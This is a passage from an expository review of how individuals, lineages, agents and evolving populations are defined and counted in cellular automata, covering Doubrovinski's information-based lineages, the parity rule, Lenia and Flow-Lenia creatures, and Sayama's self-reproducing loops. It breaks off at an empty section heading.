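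We can't follow an individual by its original material, because a bacterium replaces its molecules and is still the same bacterium. Doubrovinski therefore tracks the effects of alterations instead of resemblance. If two blocks have the same contents and we alter one, we change its future but not the other's, so the two are distinct. Doubrovinski proposed this approach and directed the work, while the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the theorems and wrote the paper.

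### Carrying alterations forward

The definitions measure information by Kolmogorov complexity. K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y. A million zeros have a low complexity, whereas a million coin tosses nearly always have a complexity of about a million bits. Unlike entropy, this measure applies to a single pattern, so it doesn't require probabilities for the starting states. No program can calculate it for every pattern, but we can prove that a pattern's complexity is low by finding a short program that produces it.

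A lineage consists of one region of cells at each step, and it has to meet two conditions. The first is that its content changes gradually. We choose a threshold of k bits and require that

max{K(new content | old content), K(old content | new content)} ≤ k

from each step to the next, when the program also knows the rule and the time. Over many steps, the content may still change completely.

A requirement that change be gradual is far too easy to meet on its own. A patch of blank cells that drifts across an empty part of the board meets it perfectly, because its content never changes. If the parent is a random pattern of 10,000 bits and k is 20, a lineage from it needs at least about 500 steps to reach blank space. A lineage from a simple parent can reach blank space almost at once.

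The other condition is that a lineage carries alterations forward. Suppose we overwrite the region with some content δ, let the rule run on, and find the content v in the lineage's region at a later step. For at least three quarters of all the possible choices of δ, we must have

K(δ | v, z) ≤ k,

where z contains the rule, the times, the original region and the state of everything outside it when we made the change. In other words, a short program can work out what we wrote. The drifting blank patch fails because whatever we write in it doesn't drift along with it.

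Two lineages are separated if, for most alterations we make to one, the other contains at most k bits of information about the alteration. An individual at a given step is a group of lineages between which alterations can pass, directly or through others in the group.

A glider would fail this test unless k were close to 22 bits, which would allow its entire content to be lost. If we overwrite a glider's 22 cells at random and look 400 steps later at the place where the glider would have been, that place is nearly always blank, and nobody could tell from it what we wrote. Unlike a glider, which persists only if its content is exactly right, Doubrovinski's individuals can hold almost any content and pass it on, as a strand of DNA can.

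### A rule that copies every pattern

Doubrovinski's main example is Edward Fredkin's parity rule. Each cell becomes the sum modulo 2 of its four neighbours, so it is on if one or three of them are on, and off otherwise.

A single on-cell turns off at the first step, and its four neighbours turn on. At the second step, the original cell has four on-neighbours and each cell diagonally next to it has two, so all of these stay off. Only the four cells two places above, below, left and right of the original turn on. The same cancellation happens at every power of two, so after 2ᵐ steps the single cell has become four cells, each 2ᵐ places from the original.

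Under this rule, the effects of different cells add modulo 2, so a pattern becomes four copies of itself after 2ᵐ steps. If the pattern fits in a square of side q, the copies don't overlap once 2ᵐ is at least q.

Between powers of two, the copies are scrambled, but the parent can still be recovered. Suppose a 2 × 2 pattern has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. After one step, the square one cell to the right contains a + d and b in its top row, and b + c and d in its bottom row. We can read b and d from the right-hand column. Adding d to the top left cell then gives a, and adding b to the bottom left cell gives c. For a larger pattern, we can work inwards from the outer column in the same way. So at every step, each of four squares contains enough information to recover the parent. One square moves in each direction, at one cell per step. Doubrovinski calls these squares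 fronts.

### Finding the descendants

We found the fronts because we knew where to look. To find descendants without assuming their location or shape, we can overwrite the parent and search for later regions from which a short program can recover the alteration. This test needs further conditions, because too many regions would otherwise qualify.

Some regions would be cells scattered across the board, picked because each happens to contain a little of the information. Doubrovinski excludes these by requiring that a short program can locate the region from what we know about the parent. "The parent's square, moved 12 cells to the right" is a short description, whereas specifying an arbitrary set of 16 cells out of 1,000 takes about 115 bits.

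A region can have a short description and still combine parts of two different copies. For a 4 × 4 parent, the outer two columns of the right-hand front reveal the parent's right half, and the outer two columns of the left-hand front reveal its left half. Together, these columns have 16 cells, the same number as the parent, and contain all its information, though the two pairs may be hundreds of cells apart. Doubrovinski calls such a region a chimera and rules it out by requiring a descendant to be connected, meaning that any cell in the region can be reached from any other by a path that stays inside the region and moves only between cells that directly affect each other.

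Finally, a descendant must be nearly as small as the smallest region that meets the other conditions. Without this limit, a square thousands of cells wide would qualify, because it is connected, easy to describe and certain to contain the alteration. A region that joins the two halves of a chimera by a long thin path would qualify for the same reasons.

### One parent, four individuals

Doubrovinski proves that the four fronts are lineages and that they are separated from step q onwards. An alteration to one front spreads by at most one cell per step, and the other fronts move away at that same speed, so it never reaches them. The parent has therefore become four individuals by step q at the latest. At every step from q onwards that is a power of two, each front contains an exact copy of the parent.

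If we counted copies instead, the population would appear to quadruple and then collapse, even though the four fronts remain the same four individuals throughout. A 4 × 4 parent has four exact copies on the board at step 8, sixteen at step 12 and four again at step 16. There are sixteen at step 12 because each of the four copies at step 4 becomes four copies eight steps later. By step 16, most of the copies' contributions have cancelled out.

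The theorem's count includes only the lineages that follow the fronts. Doubrovinski also proves that at sufficiently large powers of two, every descendant region overlaps exactly one front, and that a lineage of such regions stays with the same front from one power of two to the next. Other descendant regions may exist at the steps in between, and it remains a conjecture that all the descendant lineages form just four individuals.

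The count also depends on the threshold. If k is too small, even a perfect copy fails, because describing where it has moved takes a few bits. If k is as large as the parent's content, that content can vanish without breaking any condition, and the fronts no longer count as distinct. The split into four survives for

c ≤ k < q² − c′,

where c and c′ are constants that don't depend on the parent. Doubrovinski uses the width of this range as a graded measure of how robust a split is. For a parent of side 100, it is 10,000 bits less the two constants. Doubrovinski gives no values for the constants, so for a 4 × 4 parent, which has only 16 bits, the range may be empty.

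### The ship of Theseus

In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, a ship's owners replace its planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left, and somebody builds a second ship from the removed planks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) explains that the repaired ship and the reassembled ship each have a good claim to be the original. They can't both be the original, though, because they would then be a single ship. Some philosophers reply that the repaired ship is the same ship as the original, while the reassembled one is only the same collection of planks. David Lewis held that there were two ships all along, which shared their early history like two roads that share a stretch before a fork.

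Doubrovinski treats the ship of Theseus as a case of fission. Before the repairs there is one individual, because altering the ship affects both of the later ships. Once the old planks are in storage, altering them affects only the reassembled ship, and altering the hull affects only the repaired one, so there are two individuals. Choosing a threshold fixes the moment of the split, and there is no further fact about which ship is the original. This account is much like Lewis's fork, except that it counts one ship before the split, where Lewis counts two.

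However, whether the repaired ship is a descendant depends on how the carpenters replace the planks. If they copy each old plank exactly, including any name carved in it, the repaired ship carries alterations forward. If they fit standard planks, the carving survives only in the ship reassembled from the old ones, and the repaired ship fails the test. A thing that replaces all its material therefore remains the same individual only if the new material preserves alterations to the old.

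### When lineages exchange content

Lineages can also come together. If two of them exchange content so that alterations to each can reach the other, Doubrovinski describes them as fusing into one individual. The family tree may then contain a loop. We can count the loops by drawing each individual as a dot at each stage, with arrows to its successors:

loops = arrows − dots + number of unconnected trees.

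If a parent splits into two individuals that later fuse, the diagram has four dots and four arrows, and so 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 loop. A tree in which lineages only split has no loops.

The formal definition fits this picture badly. It counts two lineages as one individual at a given step if we can recover an alteration to one from the other, either then or at any later step. Suppose two bacteria will fuse tomorrow. If we alter one today, we may well be able to recover the alteration from both after they fuse, in which case the definition already counts them as one individual today. The transfer of a single gene might not count as a merger, because nearly the whole alteration must be recoverable from the other lineage. Doubrovinski lists constructing a cellular automaton with a provable loop as an open problem.

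### Which regions have a boundary?

The theorem about the parity rule holds for every parent, even an empty one. A blank square of side 100 on a blank board also becomes four individuals, because the conditions concern only what would happen to alterations, whatever is on the board. Doubrovinski accepts that any region can be a starting point, which gives a nested collection of parts and wholes, like cells inside an organism. We then need a way to tell which of these stand out.

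Doubrovinski proposes following an individual through copying, splitting and merging by using autonomy, an interventional counterpart of a Markov blanket. The collar of a region is the layer of cells just outside it. A region is autonomous over a period if the effects of altering it reach some later connected region in full, while altering its collar contributes at most k bits to that later region.

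Doubrovinski calculated how much information leaks from the collar of a 4 × 4 square into its right-hand front. With a collar one cell thick, 2 bits get in after four steps, 12 after seven, none after eight, 12 after 15 and none after 16. With a collar two cells thick, up to 16 bits get in, which is all the front can hold. The results are the same for every 4 × 4 square on every board, because under the parity rule the effect of an alteration doesn't depend on what else is on the board. The parent's square is therefore no more autonomous than a blank one, and the rule has no preferred individuals.

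A rule with membranes might do better, but the obvious designs fail. If the membrane is an ordinary state of the cells, overwriting the region at random destroys it. If it consists of cells that can never change or affect anything, the rule itself cuts the inside off from the outside, and we can find the inside without measuring any information. The test requires a membrane that can break but repairs itself, much as an autopoietic system keeps producing its own boundary. Doubrovinski leaves open the problem of constructing such a rule and proving that autonomy picks out only the enclosed regions.

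### Did the parent or the rule do the copying?

A family tree shows what descends from what, but not what did the copying. In 1962, Edward Moore proposed that a pattern replicates itself if, for every number N, there is a time when at least N copies of it exist. Every pattern meets this criterion under the parity rule, because there are 16 copies at one time step, 64 at another, and so on. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) attributes this copying to the "physics" of the grid rather than to anything individuals do.

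Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, alters parts of the parent to try to distinguish copying from self-construction. John von Neumann's self-copying machine has a description of itself and machinery that copies the description and builds what it specifies. A change to the description reappears in the offspring, but damage to the machinery does not, because the parent builds the offspring's machinery from the description.

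Under Doubrovinski's definition, a self-reproducer must have two parts, a description and machinery, and must keep producing copies without limit. A short program must also be able to work out the machinery from the description, and removing the machinery must stop the description from multiplying. The parity rule copies whatever is left of a pattern after we erase any part of it, so no pattern under that rule meets the definition. Doubrovinski has not yet proved that von Neumann's machine does.

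## Have agent-like entities appeared in simulated worlds?

Researchers have tested most of these criteria on very simple things, such as gliders, pairs of bits and copied squares. Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, contains patterns that look much more like organisms. Some move across the grid, regrow missing parts and change course when something gets in their way.

### A smoother Game of Life

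In Lenia, which Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, introduced, each cell has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being on or off. To update a cell, we first take a weighted average u of the values around it, often out to a distance of a dozen cells or more. The weights are called the kernel. They usually form one or more rings around the cell, and they add up to 1. A growth function then turns the average into a number between −1 and 1:

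G(u) = 2 exp[−(u − μ)² / (2σ²)] − 1.

Growth is fastest when u equals μ, and σ determines how far u can be from μ before growth turns into decay. Finally, we add a small fraction Δt of the growth to the cell's value and cut off anything below 0 or above 1:

new value = clip[old value + Δt × G(u)].

Suppose μ is 0.3, σ is 0.03 and Δt is 0.1. A cell with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 if the average around it is 0.3, but falls to about 0.43 if the average is 0.36. It grows only when the average is between about 0.265 and 0.335. As in Life, it decays if its surroundings are too empty or too crowded.

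Life is a special case of Lenia. Chan uses a radius of one cell, a time step of 1 and a kernel that gives the cell itself half the weight of each neighbour, so the weights total 8.5 before scaling. The growth function is positive when the weighted average is between 0.28 and 0.42, which corresponds to a weighted count between about 2.4 and 3.6. An on-cell with two on-neighbours scores 2.5 and stays on, while an off-cell with two on-neighbours scores 2 and stays off.

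Chan catalogued more than 400 "species" of Lenia pattern in 18 families. Many came from interactive evolution, in which a program produces variations and a person picks the promising ones, so people did much of the identifying by eye. Researchers call the compact, self-maintaining patterns solitons, but *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space* (Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) still lists the definition of a soliton as an open problem.

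Hudcová and colleagues detect moving solitons by elimination. They run each rule from patches of random noise for about 7,000 steps and check whether the grid enters a repeating loop. If it doesn't, they check whether its centre of mass settles down. Across more than 100,000 rules, the runs that did neither corresponded closely to those with moving solitons, and some of these solitons belonged to new families at settings where nobody had expected any. The criterion comes from the dynamics but applies to the whole grid, so it can show that something is moving but not which cells belong to it or how many such things there are.

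### Searching for patterns that survive obstacles

In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) searched for sensorimotor agents, which they define as systems that form their own bodies, maintain themselves as individuals and behave effectively in their surroundings. Their version of Lenia has a second layer containing obstacles, which destroy any matter that enters them. A pattern has no sensors, so it can detect an obstacle only through the damage it suffers on contact.

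The search has to find 132 numbers that specify the rule, together with a starting patch of 40 × 40 cells. It begins with 40 random attempts and then goes through 120 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The program picks a target position, usually a little further away than earlier patterns have reached.
2. It takes the rule and starting patch from the earlier attempt that ended nearest to the target, and in most rounds changes them at random.
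3. It improves them by gradient descent. It runs the world for 50 steps among randomly placed obstacles, compares the result with a disk centred on the target, and adjusts the rule and the patch slightly to reduce the difference.
4. It tests the result among 20 arrangements of obstacles and records where the pattern ended up.

This is a diversity search because the program keeps setting new targets and saves each round's result as a possible starting point for later rounds.

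Another program then filters the results for agents. It rejects patterns that vanish, spread across the grid, break into pieces or hardly move. According to the preprint by Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), each remaining pattern goes through 50 runs of 2,000 steps. Every run has 23 obstacles in random places and one in the pattern's path. A pattern qualifies as an agent if it survives at least 95 per cent of the runs. Hamon and colleagues use this score in place of the full cognitive domain that Beer calculated for the glider, because nobody could try every possible disturbance in Lenia.

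Nine of the ten searches found at least one agent. Hamon and colleagues also tried the same number of simulations with random rules and starting patches:

| | Diversity search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Candidates tested | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Moving solitons | 486 | 30 |
| Moving solitons that passed the obstacle test | 261 | 20 |

Moving patterns that people had found by hand in earlier work were generally slower and less robust than the patterns from the diversity search. They held together on an empty grid but often died when they hit an obstacle. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody knows how many attempts the earlier searches took, and those searches explored somewhat different versions of Lenia.

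The ten best patterns from the diversity search also persisted under conditions that the search had not included. They nearly always survived among 48 obstacles, and they still worked when cells updated at random moments instead of all together. But fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. When the researchers erased part of one pattern, it regrew and moved in a new direction.

### What did the search put in?

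Every cell in these worlds follows the same rule, which has no term for a body. But the search rewarded compact bodies by comparing the result with a disk, travel by moving the target further away, and survival by adding obstacles. The researchers also designed the obstacle layer by hand, which they describe as crucial. They had therefore specified a robust moving body in advance, and left open only how the cells would produce one.

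The search would have produced different patterns if the obstacles had worked differently. A pattern and its search together could therefore pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agents even if the pattern alone would fail, as with the thermostat and its designers. The search in *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (Faldor and Cully, 2024) specifies even more. It starts from a soliton that Chan had already discovered and uses scoring functions meant to capture features of life such as agency and homeostasis.

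The random search is better evidence that such patterns can arise without being specified. It used no reward, yet about one in 5,850 attempts produced a moving soliton that passed the obstacle test. The researchers still chose the range of rules and the test, but the test only selected from patterns the rules had already produced.

Some behaviour in the diversity search was also unplanned. The program had trained each pattern alone, but when the researchers put several copies in one grid, many kept apart instead of merging. Some pairs travelled together, separated briefly at an obstacle and joined up again. In other cases, two patterns collided and produced a third, which also made its way around obstacles. Hamon and colleagues suspect that the patterns keep apart because the search had trained them not to grow too much. People identified these interactions by watching, and the researchers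 acknowledge in the 2024 preprint that several of their analyses are "empirical estimations or subjective".

### Hiding part of the world

If nobody has selected a pattern for avoiding obstacles, any avoidance it shows is harder to attribute to a designer. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, published in May 2026, Cool, Hartl and colleagues took four moving creatures from Chan's catalogue and hid parts of the grid from them. A hidden cell doesn't count as empty. The rule leaves it out and takes the average over the visible cells only:

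u = (sum of weight × value over visible cells) / (sum of weights of visible cells).

The researchers placed each creature in the middle of ten different layouts of hidden regions, facing each of 360 directions, and ran the world for 2,000 steps. In a second experiment, they put a permanent hidden patch of 3 × 3 cells on each part of the creature's body in turn.

| Creature | Near hidden regions | With a hidden patch on its body |
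|---|---|---|
| Orbium | Turned away, usually before its body reached them | Died if the patch was in the middle of its front edge or in parts of its core |
| K4s | Followed the edge, or collapsed into another shape and came out facing the other way | Died in a few places, and reversed direction in others |
| K6s | Often travelled along the edge | Never died, though it sometimes changed shape or grew without limit, and turned only weakly |
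| S1s | Usually died | Died if the patch was almost anywhere along its front |

A creature generally turned away from the side the patch was on. The sharpest turns came from patches placed next to the spots where a patch was fatal, and they happened only after a long recovery in which the creature's shape was badly distorted. Cool and colleagues explain the turns by the symmetry of the rule. Because the rule treats all directions alike, the dynamics restore the creature's shape but not its old heading.

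The creatures' tendency to turn away from hidden regions has been called agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown, but it may be the same response that turns them away from crowded regions, rather than a response to missing information itself. If a quarter of a cell's kernel falls on a hidden region that is empty, leaving out those zeros raises the average by a third, so the cell updates exactly as it would if there were more matter nearby.

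Cool and colleagues describe the avoidance as "perhaps goal-directed", with the possible goal of persisting as a recognisable pattern. They say it comes from the dynamics that maintain the creature's shape, without any representation of danger. Nobody designed or selected the creatures for avoidance, so this is a better example of undesigned behaviour than the patterns trained on obstacles. But one of the four creatures did not show this behaviour, and the study provides no evidence that the others would stop turning away if turning away became more dangerous.

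People had found all four creatures beforehand, and a program judged whether they survived. It listed the values of all non-zero cells from highest to lowest and compared this list with a typical one for the species, taken from 5,400 snapshots. The program counted a creature as recovered if the difference stayed within the species' normal range for five steps, and as dead if almost no matter was left. This works whichever way a creature is facing, but it ignores where the cells are, so scattering them across the grid would not change the list. Cool and colleagues found the measure reliable for the outcomes they needed to distinguish, but it could not be used to find a creature that nobody had already identified.

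### Gliders that need a coarse simulation

Some Lenia gliders disappear in finer simulations, even though we would expect finer simulations to be more accurate, as they are for the orbits of planets. That expectation follows from Chan's hypothesis that Lenia approaches a fully continuous world as the grid, the time step and the cell values become finer.

Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Step Size is a Consequential Parameter in Continuous Cellular Automata*, found that a small glider called *Scutium gravidus* vanishes unless the time step is between about 0.245 and 0.978. According to *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* (2022), it also vanishes after 410 steps if the computer stores the cell values more precisely, and it fails on a finer grid. Orbium survived both changes for all 512 steps of the test. *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution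 of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* (2024) maps how the stability of many other gliders depends on resolution, including some in systems other than Lenia.

One suspected cause was the step that cuts off values below 0 and above 1. A variant called asymptotic Lenia doesn't need this step, because each cell moves towards a target value T(u) that is itself between 0 and 1:

rate of change = T(u) − current value.

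*Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia* (Davis, 2024) describes a glider that needs a coarse simulation. It lasts for 100 steps when the time step, Δt, is 0.2, but disappears sooner when Δt is 0.26 or 0.17. It can also fall apart on a finer grid. A program classified the glider as surviving if its total mass, the sum of its cell values, stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 times its starting value. Davis chose those limits by observing stable gliders.

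The time step is part of the rule, so steps of 0.2 and 0.17 define two different dynamical systems, and a glider can exist in one and not the other. We may therefore not be able to tell from a world's continuous equations alone which entities a simulation of it will contain. An entity in the simulation may also not exist in the world the equations describe. Repeating the run at several resolutions is a simple check. Hamon and colleagues did part of this by changing the number of cells in their patterns, and most of the patterns still worked.

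### Several species in one world

In ordinary Lenia, matter can appear and disappear, and most random rules produce patterns that vanish or fill the grid. All the creatures in one world also follow the same rule, so species with different rules can't meet. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) conserves matter and lets creatures in the same world follow different rules.

In Flow-Lenia, the growth function no longer creates or destroys matter. Its output U instead shows how strongly matter is attracted to each place, and matter flows towards higher values:

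flow = (1 − α) × (slope of U) − α × (slope of the density of matter).

α rises from 0 to 1 as a cell fills up, so matter in crowded places spreads out. The program moves each cell's matter along the flow and divides it among the cells where it lands, keeping the total constant. When Plantec and colleagues tried the same 105 random rules in both systems, most produced compact patterns in Flow-Lenia, while most of the Lenia patterns vanished or exploded. Survival is weaker evidence of self-maintenance in Flow-Lenia than in Lenia, because the matter can't vanish whatever the pattern does.

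Moving matter can also carry information. Plantec and colleagues give this matter a list of numbers that determines how strongly each kernel affects it, so different rules can operate in different parts of the same grid. When matter with different lists arrives in one cell, the program picks one list at random, favouring the list attached to more matter. If two streams bring 2 units and 1 unit, the program picks the larger stream's list with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73 per cent. One species can therefore grow by converting another's matter to its own rule.

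The researchers started worlds with 64 random patches and ran them for 500,000 steps, with occasional mutations that altered the lists in a 10 × 10 area. They compared this basic version with one in which the program kept removing matter and adding new random patches, and with another in which matter decayed unless it absorbed food.

To measure evolution, they treated each distinct list as a species and recorded its share p of the total mass M. At each recording, a species whose share had risen gained

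M × (new p − old p)²

points of "non-neutral evolutionary activity", and other species gained nothing. If the total mass is 1,000, a species that grows from 10 to 30 per cent gains 40 points. The activity of the whole world is the sum for all surviving species.

By this measure, the worlds with added patches were the most active and the basic worlds the least. But total mass, which enters the formula directly, could change in the worlds with added patches or food. When Plantec and colleagues divided by total mass, the order reversed, contrary to their expectation that turnover and limited resources would drive evolution.

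The number of species rose less than proportionally with the mutation rate, which the researchers interpret as a sign of competition. This is weak evidence that some species were fitter than others, because species on a grid with a fixed amount of matter can replace one another by chance, and this alone could keep the number down.

A larger difficulty is that the measure counts two lists as different species if they differ by even a tiny amount, even when the creatures they produce look and behave alike. Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that this definition may not capture what species are in Flow-Lenia, and suggest looking for clusters of similar lists that change together. They also often saw stable structures that looked like one creature but contained several lists. They conclude that the definition of an individual needs work too, and suggest trying measures like those of Krakauer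 and colleagues. Because the program tracks lists and their mass, we can't determine from its results how many creatures were born or died.

The count also depends on what happens when streams meet. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* that if the program averages the lists instead of picking one, there are almost as many "species" as cells, and evolutionary activity is close to zero. They also applied diversity search to whole worlds, scoring them by evolutionary activity, how well a video of the run compressed and how matter was spread out. They divided the range of possible scores into bins, of which their search reached 576 and random search reached 205. In some of these worlds, large patterns made of several lists appeared to feed on smaller ones, but people identified this by watching the videos.

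### Counting cells by their nuclei

Counting individuals requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Guillet and Jülicher (2026), in *Continuous Game of Life*, use such a rule for patterns that look like dividing biological cells. Their simulated world has continuous space and time. The value at each point moves towards a target that depends on two averages, one over a small neighbourhood and one over a neighbourhood three times as wide. With the right settings, the patterns have a nucleus and a shell, and they can divide, glide and disappear.

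Guillet and Jülicher tuned the settings by hand to get this behaviour. They then limited the total resource available for growth, so growth slowed as the cells used it up. When space was plentiful, the population levelled off, and the cells stayed elongated just short of dividing. The limit changed the effective settings by only about 1 per cent, so the world was already close to this balance, and the limit did not create the cells from scratch.

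A program counts the cells by finding connected regions where M is above a threshold. The threshold has a basis in the rule, where the conditions for maintaining a shell change around that value to those for maintaining a nucleus. The program therefore counts nuclei, and a nucleus can divide before its shell does. With some settings, the cell dies shortly after its nucleus divides, and the program would count two individuals where a biologist might see one failed division. With others, the nucleus keeps lengthening without dividing, and the program would count a single cell even if it wound across the whole grid.

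## Why does evolution need individuals to disappear?

In Guillet and Jülicher's simulated world, whether we count nuclei or whole cells changes the size of the population. It also changes how many offspring a cell has left, and so whether natural selection seems to favour cells like it.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

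- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. They don't mention genes, and Lewontin applies them to molecules, chromosomes and whole populations as well as to organisms. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the heredity condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because offspring need to inherit only the trait, not its effect on fitness. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to fitness from then on.

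Each condition assumes that we can tell individuals apart and count them. Variation is a difference between individuals. Fitness is the number of offspring an individual produces, or the rate at which it produces them. To measure heredity, we have to match offspring with their parents. Sayama and Nehaniv compare "individual" in this theory to "point" and "line" in geometry, which the axioms use without defining. Because the theory leaves "individual" undefined, it applies equally well to bacteria, viruses and strings of bits, but we can't use it to identify the individuals.

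### Room, turnover and lifespan

Lewontin's conditions include neither death nor scarcity. He says that selection occurs even between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, as long as one divides faster.

Godfrey-Smith works through a case of this kind. Every A cell divides in two after one day, and every B cell after two days. If l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, each type eventually multiplies by a factor λ per day, where

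Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x) = 1.

For A, this gives 2/λ = 1, so λ is 2. For B, it gives 2/λ² = 1, so λ is √2, or about 1.41. If we start with one cell of each type, we have 1,024 A cells and 32 B cells after ten days. A's share has risen from 50 to 97 per cent, although every cell has exactly two offspring and none has died.

Now suppose the vessel has room for only 1,056 cells. It fills up on the tenth day, and if no cell ever dies, the mixture stays at 97 per cent A. Even a mutant that could divide every hour would have no room for its offspring. So the proportions in a population can change without any deaths, but in a finite world the change soon stops. Sayama and Nehaniv include both finite lifetimes and finite space and resources in their list of conditions for Darwinian evolution, because they want generations to keep replacing one another.

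Deaths make room, and they let variants that arise late spread as far as the early ones did. They also make lifespan matter. Suppose that a "quick" loop tries to copy itself every 100 steps and lasts for 500, while a "durable" loop tries every 150 steps and lasts for 900. An attempt succeeds only if the copy lands in free space. If a fraction s of the space is free, each population grows per step by

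s/(time between copies) − 1/(lifespan).

In an almost empty world, where s is close to 1, the quick loops grow by 0.8 per cent per step and the durable ones by 0.56 per cent. But the quick loops need at least 20 per cent of the space to be free to maintain their numbers, while the durable ones need about 17 per cent. Once the durable loops have left only about 17 per cent of the space free, the quick ones die faster than they can copy themselves. Selection can therefore favour a different type in a crowded world than in an empty one.

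### Three loops on a finite grid

Three self-copying patterns, each based on the one before, come close to a controlled test of what death contributes to evolution. Christopher Langton, who founded artificial life as a research field, published the first, a loop, in 1984. It runs in a cellular automaton and consists of a square channel of cells with a protective sheath on either side and an arm sticking out. A sequence of signals circulates in the channel. When they reach the tip of the arm, some signals lengthen it and others turn it left. After three turns, the arm meets its own base and closes into a new loop, which contains a copy of the signals and separates from its parent.

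On an unlimited grid, the colony keeps spreading. *Self-reproduction of the SR loop in finite space* (Sayama, 1998) shows that on a finite grid whose opposite edges join, the colony grows regularly until its own edges meet. The collisions then put the cells into arrangements that never occur in normal copying, and the loops stop working. The grid fills with static patterns, including the "corpses" of loops, and permanently stops changing.

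In 1998, Hiroki Sayama added a state that dissolves whatever structure it spreads through. In *Death as structural dissolution of the SDSR loop* (1998), a loop starts to extend its arm into space that another loop occupies. The dissolving state appears in the channel near the obstruction, travels round the loop and removes the sheath piece by piece until nothing is left. This frees space for other loops, so copying can continue more or less indefinitely on a finite grid, as *Self-reproduction of the SDSR loop in finite space* (1998) shows.

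These loops die, but they don't evolve. The rule that governs them covers only the situations that arise in ordinary copying. In *Merger of two SDSR loops by direct interaction of phenotypes* (1998), two loops that collide without dissolving form a structure with a new shape, but it never moves or reproduces, so the new shape can't be inherited.

Selection does work on these loops if somebody supplies the variants. Sayama numbers "species" of loop by their size. In *Struggle for existence between SDSR loops of species 4 and 6* (1998), species 4 starts in two quarters of a 200 × 200 grid and species 6 in the other two, and species 4 eventually eliminates species 6. The larger species can also win, as species 9 does after a long contest in *Struggle for existence between SDSR loops of species 7 and 9* (1998). These worlds had heredity, differences in fitness and death, but no source of new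 variants that could reproduce.

Collisions are a source of variation in the evoloop, which Sayama (1999) introduced in *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata space*. Sayama revised the rule so that copying still works in many irregular situations, and kept the dissolving state for the rest. *Variation of evoloops by direct interaction of phenotypes* (1998) describes a collision that changes the length of a species 9 loop's arm. The arm closes into a slightly smaller rectangular loop, which then produces a species 7 loop that can copy itself. Damage to the body under construction therefore changes the signals that the new loop carries and passes on.

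Smaller loops copy themselves faster. *Spontaneous evolution of the evoloops in finite space* (1998) follows a population descended from a single species 13 loop on a 200 × 200 grid. Smaller and smaller loops take over until the grid is full of species 4 loops. The rule contains no measure of fitness and no term for a loop. It also contains no randomness, so the same starting grid always produces the same evolutionary history.

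| | Langton's loop (1984) | Dissolving loop (1998) | Evoloop (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop has no room | It stops and stays in place | It dissolves | It usually dissolves |
| Two loops collide | They stop working | They dissolve or leave a sterile structure | Some collisions produce variants that can copy themselves |
| Result on a finite grid | Copying ends | Copying continues without evolution | Smaller loops take over |

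Death was therefore not sufficient for evolution. Sayama (1998) attributes the evoloop's success to the combination of mortality, interaction between individuals and robustness to variation. The comparison of the three designs is weaker evidence that death was necessary, because it includes no design that tolerates collisions but cannot dissolve. Langton's loops provide a better argument for that, because they filled the grid and even a perfect variant would have had no room to copy itself.

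### Detecting every birth and death

The evoloop's rule doesn't refer to loops, so a program that only applies the rule doesn't track how many there are. Salzberg, Antony and Sayama (2004), in *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops*, found two local events that mark a loop's birth and death. When a new loop separates from its parent, a cell briefly enters a state that cuts the "umbilical cord" between them. When a loop dies, a particular part of its inner sheath disappears. Their simulator detects these events as it updates the cells, with almost no extra computation.

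At each birth, the simulator reads the new loop's signals in order, starting from where the cord was cut, and writes them as a sequence of the letters G (grow straight), T (turn) and C (filler). A species is now a particular combination of sequence, loop length and loop width. The simulator records the time of birth and the species of parent and offspring, which is enough to reconstruct the family tree of species.

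The records contained far more variety than expected. Earlier work had treated all loops of one size as the same species. Salzberg and colleagues worked out which sequences allow a loop of size n to copy itself exactly, and estimated their number as the number of ways to choose n − 2 things from 2n − 2. This gives 15 species of size 4, 210 of size 6 and more than two billion of size 18. They ran all of these sequences up to size 9, and all worked.

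The differences affect survival even between loops that take equally long to copy themselves. Salzberg and colleagues set all 15 species of size 4 against one another in pairs, for 100,000 steps each. Some consistently did better than others, and these tended to form denser colonies. In a run that began with a loop of size 8, the loops evolved down to size 4 as expected, but the dominant species then kept changing, towards denser colonies and better survival against competitors, which a record of sizes alone would not have shown.

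Salzberg and colleagues also found that mutations never remove certain sections of the sequence from a line of loops that can still copy themselves. When they inserted a long section of this kind, the population couldn't evolve below size 15, which weakened the usual advantage of small size. One such run lasted more than six million steps and produced 7,106 species, of which 58 could copy themselves exactly. Different species dominated at different times until the population died out by accident.

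This kind of record was missing from Flow-Lenia, where a program tracked lists of numbers instead of creatures. But the two markers work only because Salzberg and colleagues already knew how a loop is built and how it reproduces. If evolution had produced something that copied itself without an umbilical cord, the simulator would not have recorded its births.

### Gliders without descendants

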